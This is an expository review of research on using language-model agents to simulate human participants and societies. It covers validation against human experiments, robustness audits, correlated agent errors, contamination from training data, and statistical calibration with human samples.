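A person could make the same point as the original reply in other words and still get a low BLEU score. But results were similar on a measure of meaning. Fine-tuning helped in both languages, and German replies remained furthest from the originals. A separate model predicted whether a user would reply to a post, scoring 0.98 out of 1 in English and 0.70 in German. It counted every post without a reply as one the user had chosen to ignore, although many users may never have seen the post.

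Münker and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is often not enough and that a simulation validated in one setting can't be trusted in another. The first conclusion may depend on their model, which had only 3 billion parameters. The second seems safer, but the gap between their English and German results may not be due to the languages themselves. They had collected 17.8 million English replies and 185,000 German ones, and the base model's training data probably also contained far more English.

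### Cooperation, gossip and exclusion

Laboratory games offer a cleaner test because results from human players already exist. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) repeats a 2014 experiment with GPT-4o agents in Concordia. In each round, four players receive ten points each and decide how many to put into a shared fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A player gets back only half of each point they contribute, so each earns the most by keeping everything, although all four earn more if everyone contributes than if no one does. In a second condition, players can send notes about someone to that person's next partners. In a third, they can also vote to exclude someone from a round.

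Cross and colleagues tried to reproduce six findings about people with agents. People contributed more with gossip than without, and most when they could also exclude someone. Over the rounds, contributions rose with exclusion and fell in the other two conditions. Agents with a persona and a step for thinking about other players' minds reproduced three of the six findings. Adding a step for thinking about long-term earnings raised this to five. The agents missed only the decline under gossip, where their contributions stayed level. Adding a step for considering emotions made the match with people worse.

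Cross and colleagues acknowledge that choosing components until the data fit gives the researcher a lot of freedom. The earnings step also prompts agents to think about the incentive that makes people stop contributing. But its wording was the same in every condition, so it can't by itself explain why the conditions differed. The improved agents still reproduced the results of a separate experiment on punishment.

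Cross and colleagues then added a discussion before each round, which the original experiment did not have, and average contributions rose by about 7%. The model could not have copied that number from the 2014 paper, but it may have learned the direction of the effect from other research, since social scientists have long reported that groups who talk cooperate more.

A simulated group can also behave realistically when its individual members don't. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared nine open models with people who had played a Prisoner's Dilemma against their neighbours on a large network. They continued with Llama 4, which came closest. Cooperation among its agents fell over the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among the people. But on a regular grid, individual cooperation rates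 varied less among agents (standard deviation 0.069) than among people (0.170), and the agents responded differently to their neighbours' choices than people did.

When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random, the correlation between the group's ups and downs and those of the human group rose from 0.28 to 0.47. Some of the human participants may also have played at random. Even so, a match that improves when random players are added is poor evidence that the other agents think as people do.

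### Robustness audits

A result should also hold under changes that ought not to matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both had a persona describing a strategic player who wants to maximise their payoff. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a descriptive bullet list than when it was a paragraph of prose. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. Each condition had 30 runs.

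Describing the same game in moral terms also raised cooperation, but changing the format of the agents' memories made little difference. It would have been hard to predict which of these details mattered.

The second test was a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation, where some changes should matter. When Ye and colleagues started with slightly more links between like-minded agents, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46% to 54%. A study that used only one of these networks could have reported that an echo chamber formed or that none did, depending on the network. Increasing the number of posts in each agent's feed from five to ten raised the share from 54% to 57%.

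Ye and colleagues propose an audit that starts from the claim a researcher wants to make. The researcher lists changes to the simulation, marks which are relevant to the claim, and decides in advance what results would support it. Changes can affect the simulation's design, such as the model or the network, or only how the design is presented to the model, such as the order of instructions. If the claim fails under a relevant change, the researcher narrows it to the conditions where it holds. If it fails when only the presentation changes, such as when a paragraph is reformatted as a list, it was a product of the implementation. Causal claims need more checks than exploratory work, and policy advice needs the most.

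An obvious objection is that a full audit takes too many runs. The audit covers thirteen kinds of change, so trying two alternatives of each, one at a time, with 30 runs on each of four models, would take 3,120 runs. Ye and colleagues answer that researchers should test the changes most likely to undermine their claim and say which ones they skipped. An audit also can't show that a result is true of people. Changing the persona's format barely affected DeepSeek's agents, but they could still cooperate far more or less than people do.

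### Why a thousand agents may be worth three

A poll of 1,000 people is more precise than a poll of ten because individual errors tend to cancel out. Agents that share an underlying model also share some of its errors, and those don't cancel. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) divides each agent's error into a part b that all the agents share and a part ξ of its own. If σ² is the variance of one agent's error and ρ is the share of it that comes from b, then the average of k agents has variance

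σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

ρ is also the correlation between any two agents' errors. With ρ = 0.3 and k = 1,000, the variance is σ² × 300.7 / 1,000, or about 0.30 of one agent's. Independent agents would bring it down to 0.001. Dividing k by the term in square brackets gives the number of independent agents that would be equally precise, a correction that survey statisticians have long used for people sampled in clusters. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies it to language models.

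| Agents | Variance of the average (one agent = 1) | Equivalent independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.370 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.307 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.301 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.300 | 3.3 |

The effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between agents' answers. Lowering the correlation to 0.05 would raise this ceiling to 20, so the correlation matters far more than the number of agents. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.3, treating the agents as independent gives a margin of error about seventeen times too small. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and researchers would have to estimate the real figure by comparing simulated answers with human ones, because the agents' answers alone aren't enough. If assistant training makes every agent ten points too favourable to regulation, 1,000 agents will agree on the wrong figure, and a second run will repeat the error.

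Giving the agents something to read doesn't remove the limit. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a similar limit when many agents extract information from the same unreliable document. Interaction can raise the correlation further, because agents tend to conform. People influence one another too, so for a claim about a society, each run counts as one piece of evidence, however many agents it contains. Ye and colleagues counted their results this way.

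Large populations can still be necessary. In another OASIS experiment, which used false posts, agents showed a herd effect in a group of 10,000 but not in a group of 100. Group size was part of what that experiment tested, and a researcher would need repeated runs at each size to be sure of the difference.

### Exploring mechanisms without forecasting

Defenders reply that these simulations have purposes besides forecasting. Like Schelling's model of segregation, a simulation with language models can test whether a proposed mechanism is plausible, and under what conditions, before anyone pays for a study with people.

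*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market that would be hard to experiment on, with AI developers, funders, a regulator, news media and customers interacting over 40 rounds. It tests what happens when the makers of a benchmark keep its questions secret. Secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that the gap follows partly from how they built the model.

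The design also makes the mechanism easier to inspect than in most such simulations. Language models make only the strategic decisions, such as how a developer divides its budget, while written rules govern the customers and the market. In a second version, simple rules replace the language models. A pattern that appears in both versions doesn't depend on anything hidden in the language model.

This defence works best when the simulation could have turned out otherwise. If rewriting a persona as a list can turn cooperators into defectors, we learn very little from finding that cooperation is possible. An exploratory result is more useful when it leads to a definite prediction. In their other experiment, Cross and colleagues let agents pay to punish someone who had treated a third person selfishly. When later partners would know about the punishment, 64.8% of the agents punished, compared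 with 48.9% when nobody would know. Cross and colleagues infer that reputation explains some, but not most, of the punishment, and they propose testing this with human players.

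## When simulated results count as evidence about people

Cross and colleagues propose using human players to test their simulated result on punishment. Some other researchers skip that check and treat a simulated result as a finding about people. Others collect a small human sample and use it to correct the simulated answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares these strategies.

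| Strategy | Main assumption | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Validate, then simulate: compare simulations with people on known cases, then simulate new cases alone | The match on known cases carries over to new ones | A rough prediction, with no known margin of error |
| Simulate, then validate: simulate many possible studies, then run the promising ones with people | The simulation picks out promising studies better than chance | A decision about what to test, with the human study as the evidence |
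| Statistical calibration: measure the simulation's error in a human sample and subtract it | The sample represents the simulated population, and the model did not train on it | An estimate with a margin of error |

Researchers using the first strategy differ in how far they generalise. Some only change the number of rounds in a game they have already tested with people. Binz and colleagues wrote that Centaur can simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language". Kozlowski and Evans suggest simulating people from the past, or experiments too harmful to run, such as new versions of the Stanford Prison Experiment. In those cases, researchers could not collect human answers to check the simulation against.

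### Replaying published experiments

Researchers can test a simulation by running experiments whose human results are already known. Cui, Li and Zhou did this with 156 studies in psychology and management. Hullman and colleagues report that the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects (the difference that one factor makes on its own). But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

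Taken together, these figures are much less encouraging than the first one alone. Suppose a researcher thinks a new idea has a 30% chance of being right, and one model has both of these rates. After a significant simulated result, the probability that the effect is real is

0.30 × 0.81 / (0.30 × 0.81 + 0.70 × 0.83) = 0.29

The researcher has learned nothing, because simulations show an effect about as often when there is none as when there is one. The real situation may be somewhat better, since both figures are maximums across several models and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. Simulated answers also vary too little, which makes small differences look significant, so a researcher could reduce false positives by using a stricter threshold for significance.

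The share of main effects the models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive subjects such as race and gender. *The AI interviewer* gives slightly different figures for the same project, perhaps from another version. It reports that GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions across 154 experiments. In an interaction, one factor changes the effect of another, as when a message persuades young people but not old ones.

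Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) obtained better results in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. They collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had registered all the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the material from each experiment, had it answer as a range of invented Americans, and compared the average answers between conditions, as they would with people.

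In an earlier working paper on the project, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. Hullman and colleagues put the correlation for Cui's 156 studies at roughly 0.5. The selection of experiments may explain part of the difference. Errors in the human results lower the correlation even for a perfect simulation, and large, preregistered experiments should contain fewer such errors.

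Predicted effects can correlate highly with measured ones and still be the wrong size. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz, GPT-4 overestimated effects by about a factor of two, and human forecasters made the same mistake. Such predictions could help a campaign choose between two messages, but not decide whether the better one is worth its cost.

Accuracy also fell outside ordinary survey experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which each compare many interventions at once. The correlations were lower, but comparable to those of expert forecasters. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis and colleagues, 2025) adds that GPT-4's correlations were low for field experiments, which measure behaviour in everyday settings, and for differences in effects between demographic groups.

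*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a result that seems more positive, about 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments in economics, according to *The AI interviewer*. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how accurate it would be to always guess the most common outcome. The correlation between predicted and actual effects could also be low, since a model may pick the right conclusion but misjudge the size of the effect.

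If a simulation predicts experimental results as well as expert forecasters do, its predictions are useful wherever an expert's guess would be. But social scientists still run the experiment before publishing a finding about people, because experts are often wrong.

### Twelve well-supported studies

Published results can be wrong, so a simulation that fails to reproduce one may be more accurate than the original study. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by scoring only hypotheses that later, independent human research supported. Their benchmark, HumanStudy-Bench, reconstructs 12 studies with 45 such hypotheses. They ran ten models with four kinds of prompt each and simulated 6,588 participants for every combination.

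Their first score asks whether the human and simulated data support the same conclusion. For each statistical test, they estimate the probabilities that the effect is positive, negative or absent, once from the human data (h) and once from the simulated data (a):

agreement = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀

Suppose the human data give probabilities of 0.95 for a positive effect, 0.01 for a negative effect and 0.04 for no effect, and the simulated data give 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85. The agreement is 0.095 + 0.0005 + 0.034, or about 0.13. It is low because the people showed a positive effect and the simulations probably showed none. The best combination of model and prompt had an average agreement of 0.589. Scores on individual tests were often extreme, with 25% above 0.9 and 31% below 0.1.

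The second score compares the sizes of the effects. It equals 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they are no closer than unrelated numbers would be. No combination scored above 0.292.

When people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people prefer a sure option when the outcomes are described as gains and a gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. The simulated participants often chose the sure option in both cases. In another study, students thought their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were. The gap was 1.71 points among the human participants, and the median gap in the simulations was 0.63.

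Errors in both directions are harder to correct than GPT-4's general exaggeration of effects. If a model doubled every effect, a researcher could halve them all, but no single factor can correct a model that doubles one effect and shrinks another to a third of its true size.

More detailed prompts did not reliably improve agreement. Telling a model to act as a human participant slightly lowered average agreement. Adding demographic details raised it by 0.034, and adding a life story as well left the average almost unchanged. But the life story improved agreement by more than 0.02 for 15 hypotheses and worsened it by more than 0.02 for 11. A researcher who chose a prompt because it improved accuracy on one effect could therefore reduce accuracy on another. Many of the models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, are the small, cheap members of their families, so these scores are weaker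 evidence about the strongest models.

### When the model has read the study

A model will look more accurate than it is if its training data included the results it is tested on. Suppose a model predicts 95% of results correctly when the study was in its training data and 60% when it wasn't. If 70 of the 100 studies in a test were in the training data, the model scores 84.5%. A researcher who then uses it to predict the result of a new experiment should expect 60% accuracy.

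The best way to check whether a model is only recalling published results is to test it on studies that can't have been in its training data. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that the correlations remained high for experiments that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff. This is the strongest evidence that its predictions don't depend only on recall. Such checks are rare. Hullman and colleagues note that, of the 53 studies Anthis and colleagues reviewed, only the one by Ashokkumar and colleagues compared models' predictions with human forecasts on new scenarios.

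HumanStudy-Bench uses published experiments, including several textbook classics, so the models' training data probably includes descriptions of many of them. This makes the models' successes less impressive and their failures more striking. A model may be able to explain Tversky and Kahneman's result and still not reproduce it when it plays one participant at a time. Peng and colleagues' twins, by contrast, reproduced a famous experiment on defaults but not a new one of the same kind. Training on descriptions of a study evidently affects some simulations and not others, so researchers can't correct for it by applying the same adjustment to every result.

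Researchers can also avoid the problem by using a model with public training data, but the models that imitate people best are usually large commercial ones, whose developers seldom release that data. For a limited set of cases, Manning and Horton developed a method that doesn't need the training data. They first define every scenario they care about, for example by varying the number of players and the amount of money in a game. They then run a random sample of these scenarios with people, use one part of the sample to choose the prompt, and measure accuracy on the other part. Because the sample is random, the measured accuracy applies to the whole set even if the model has memorised some of it, but it may not apply to games outside the set.

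Even an unpublished experiment may closely resemble older ones. If dozens of studies have tested similar appeals to climate voters, a model can predict the next result by recalling the general pattern. This is a legitimate way to forecast, and experts do it too, but it is likely to work worst when the result would surprise everyone. Josef Brüderl of LMU Munich, quoted in taz, fears that if researchers publish simulated results as findings, later models will train on them and produce more like them.

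### Accurate answers, wrong conclusions

Even if a model predicts people's answers almost perfectly without having been trained on any of the relevant studies, its few errors can still invalidate a study when they are related to the comparison the researcher wants to make.

For example, a researcher wants to know whether supporters of two parties give different amounts to charity. In reality both groups give $50 on average. The model is $2 too high for one party and $2 too low for the other. Its average error is zero and no group is off by more than 4%, yet the simulation shows a difference of $4 that doesn't exist. In general, if Z marks which group a person belongs to and ε is the simulation's error, the estimated difference between the groups is wrong by

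Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

With two groups of equal size, this is 1 / 0.25, or $4. A larger simulated sample only makes the false difference look more certain.

Egami and colleagues demonstrated the danger with labels that a model got right 90% of the time. When they used the labels in a regression, the estimate was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The risk is greatest for questions about groups, because the errors of simulated people often differ by group. In Park and colleagues' study, for instance, simulated attitudes followed political ideology too closely, which would produce a false difference between parties.

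Ludwig and colleagues identified two conditions that must hold for a researcher to use simulated answers in place of human ones without correction. The model must not have trained on the relevant cases, and its errors must not change the averages behind the estimate. A researcher can sometimes establish the first condition, but establishing the second requires knowing how the errors are distributed, which takes the human answers that the simulation was meant to replace. For this reason, Hullman and colleagues accept uncorrected substitution for exploring ideas but not for confirming them.

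### Simulating first to decide what to test

If people take part in the final study, mistakes in the simulation cost money but don't end up as false findings. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a researcher who suspects that mindfulness exercises make students more willing to study. There are many possible exercises and many ways to measure willingness, and most combinations probably show no effect.

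Suppose 10 of 100 possible designs would work. If the simulation flags 80% of those and 30% of the others, the researcher has 35 candidates, of which 8 work. The success rate in the human studies rises from 10% to 23%. But with the highest rates from Cui's 156 studies, the simulation would flag about 83 designs, of which 8 work, and the researcher would do no better than by choosing at random. The value of this strategy therefore depends on how often the simulation finds effects that aren't there.

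Small effects are harder to predict by simulation, and most effects in social science are small. Manning and colleagues simulated four social situations, including bargaining over a mug, and predicted the direction of 12 causal effects. They got 10 right, and the two errors were among the smaller effects. Some researchers therefore suggest using simulations only to rank designs. The high correlation that Ashokkumar and colleagues found supports this use for survey experiments on the general public, but the ranking will be least reliable among designs with similar effects.

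Human pilot studies are often so small that chance produces most of their promising results. A simulated pilot can be as large as the researcher likes, which removes nearly all chance results but doesn't reduce the model's bias. Simulations can also reveal confusing questions before researchers pay participants to answer them, or help researchers decide which old findings to retest.

When a simulation wrongly rejects a design, nobody sees the mistake. In the example with 35 candidates, two designs that would have worked are never tested on people. If many laboratories use the same model, they will tend to overlook the same effects. Messeri and Crockett call the result an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers believe they have searched everywhere when they have searched only where the model works well. Hullman and colleagues recommend that laboratories report which designs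 they screened and how, along with the human results. To measure what the screening misses, a laboratory could also test a few randomly chosen rejected designs on people.

### Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

Statistical calibration makes use of simulated answers without assuming that they are accurate. Let Y be a person's answer and f the simulated answer for the same person. Since Y = f + (Y − f), the average human answer in a population is the average simulated answer plus the average difference between the two. A researcher can estimate the first part from a large number of simulations, N, and the second from a smaller number of people, n:

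estimate = average of f over N + average of (Y − f) over n

Suppose a city simulates 5,000 residents' answers to a yes-or-no question, and 62% say yes. It also asks 200 real residents, picked at random from the same population, and simulates those 200 as well. Of the 200 real residents, 50% say yes, compared with 60% of their simulations. Correcting the first result for this gap gives an estimate for the whole population of 0.62 + (0.50 − 0.60), or 0.52.

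The estimate is higher than the 50% found among the people because the 200 residents the city happened to pick seem slightly more likely than the others to say no. Of their simulations, 60% said yes, compared with 62% of the other 5,000.

To find the margin of error, we need the variance of each part. Suppose human answers have a variance of 0.25, simulated answers 0.24 and the differences 0.16. The estimate's variance is then

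0.16 / 200 + 0.24 / 5,000 = 0.000848

The 200 people alone would give a variance of 0.25 / 200, or 0.00125. The calibrated estimate has a variance of 0.000848, so it is as precise as a survey of about 295 people (0.25 / 0.000848). The margin of error shrinks from 6.9 percentage points to 5.7. The 5,000 simulations without correction would give a margin of only 1.4 points, but the interval would be centered around 62% and would miss the true value.

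More simulations would add very little. With an unlimited number, the second term disappears, and the 200 people give about as much precision as 312 people would without simulations. The gain depends mostly on how closely each simulation's answers match those of the person it simulates. For yes-or-no answers with these averages, a difference variance of 0.16 means that people and their simulations agree 83% of the time.

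The gain vanishes when the variance of the differences reaches about 0.24, which corresponds to 75% agreement. Beyond that point, correcting the simulations adds more noise than it removes, and the city would do better to ignore them. A method called prediction-powered inference avoids this loss by giving the simulations a weight, λ:

estimate = average of Y over n − λ × (average of f over n − average of f over N)

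With λ = 1 this is the same estimate as before, and with λ = 0 it is the human average alone. The best value depends on how strongly human and simulated answers vary together:

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [Var(f) × (1 + n/N)]

In the example, λ is about 0.66 and the estimate becomes 0.513. The table shows how informative the sample of 200 people is at different levels of agreement, with the other figures unchanged.

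| Person and simulation agree | Variance of the difference | Worth with λ = 1 | Worth with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 502 people | 557 people |
| 83% | 0.16 | 295 | 355 |
| 75% | 0.24 | 200 | 267 |
| 65% | 0.34 | 143 | 220 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 100 | 200 |

With the best weight λ, the simulations can't make the estimate less precise, and they make it more precise unless human and simulated answers are unrelated. In practice the researcher has to estimate λ from the same data, so with a very small sample the simulations can still make the estimate slightly less precise.

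Gains in real studies have been near the bottom of this table. Broska, Howes and van Loon combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. Hullman and colleagues report that the combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. For a simple average, a gain of this size would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.35 between each person's answer and the simulated one. Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14% in two surveys, using 100 people's answers for the correction.

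Hullman and colleagues think better models and methods could improve on this, but people's own inconsistency limits how much. Richer descriptions might also help, as they did in Park and colleagues' study, but they can be hard to collect. A city can take demographic profiles for 5,000 residents from a census, but to simulate those residents from interviews, it would have to interview each of them.

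The correction also depends on how the researcher chose the human sample. If the 200 people are students and the 5,000 simulations represent all adults, the difference measured among students may not apply to anyone else. Correcting the overall average also doesn't correct the average for every group. The simulations might be 20 points too high for older residents and exactly right for younger ones. Ludwig and colleagues' version of calibration estimates the error separately for different kinds of people or questions, but that takes a larger human sample, and a large enough sample can answer the question without simulations. In the city's case, the simulations are worthwhile if they cost less than surveying another 95 people, or another 155 if the best weight is used.

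### The dispute over validation

Larooij and Törnberg doubt that the field deserves much trust. They reviewed 35 studies in which several agents interact to imitate human social behaviour. Fifteen relied only on subjective validation, such as raters or the researchers themselves judging whether the behaviour was plausible, and 22 used it as their main method. Some asked a language model to judge the output. Most reported a single run, which Larooij and Törnberg compare to drawing general conclusions from one case.

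About half the studies used some objective comparison with outside data, which is an improvement on older agent-based models, but many compared the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a feed algorithm affects users, researchers need to check what users share and whom they follow, because the algorithm works through those choices. Checking that the posts read like human posts is little help.

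Cost is one reason for the single runs. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that simulating 100 agents for 100 steps costs about $5 per run with a very cheap model and $100 with a better one, at June 2025 prices. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten repetitions each, takes 1,000 runs, or $5,000 with the cheap model. They put the cost with the better model at half a million dollars, but at their figure of $100 per run it would be $100,000.

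Larooij and Törnberg's deeper concern is that simulations with language models lack the advantages of both simple models and models closely fitted to data. A simple model such as Schelling's is useful because anyone can follow how it works, and a closely fitted model can be useful even if it is too complicated to understand. Simulations with language models are complicated and, so far, poorly fitted to data. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the best use of these simulations may be to develop ideas at an early stage.

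Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that simulation is promising and its problems are tractable. They base this partly on the 70 survey experiments, where GPT-4 predicted results as well as or better than human forecasters. They also say that most studies have used prompts containing little more than a participant's demographics and the question. If so, the existing results may understate what is possible.

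The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of simulation. Larooij and Törnberg excluded simulations whose agents don't interact, including those of Argyle and colleagues and the interview study by Park and colleagues, while the 70 experiments involve no interaction. GPT-4 could predict how separate individuals respond to a message and still predict poorly what happens when they talk to one another for a month. Success at the first task is encouraging, but it can't validate simulations of people interacting.

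They disagree more directly about whether the known faults can be fixed, and the evidence is mixed. Interviews improved Park and colleagues' simulations on survey questions but not on economic games, and life stories made no difference on average in HumanStudy-Bench. However, those life stories were invented, while the interviews were with the people being simulated. Simulations may improve only when given real information about the people they simulate, and only on questions related to that information.

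*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data in social science experiments* suggests an approach that doesn't depend on settling this. It calls replacing human participants unreliable, though simulations sometimes approximate human behaviour, and focuses on other uses of the models' predictions. One is calibration, which remains valid when the simulations are poor and becomes more useful as they improve. However, calibration works best for averages and differences in surveys and experiments. For a simulated society, one shared case would be a whole human group observed under the same conditions, and researchers rarely have more than a few of those.

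Larooij and Törnberg's review is limited because one person did all the coding and the search ended in March 2025. Some later studies have addressed part of its criticism by comparing groups of agents with groups of people over repeated runs. But Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' agents resembled people only as a group, not individually, which shows why Larooij and Törnberg ask for more than a matching outcome.
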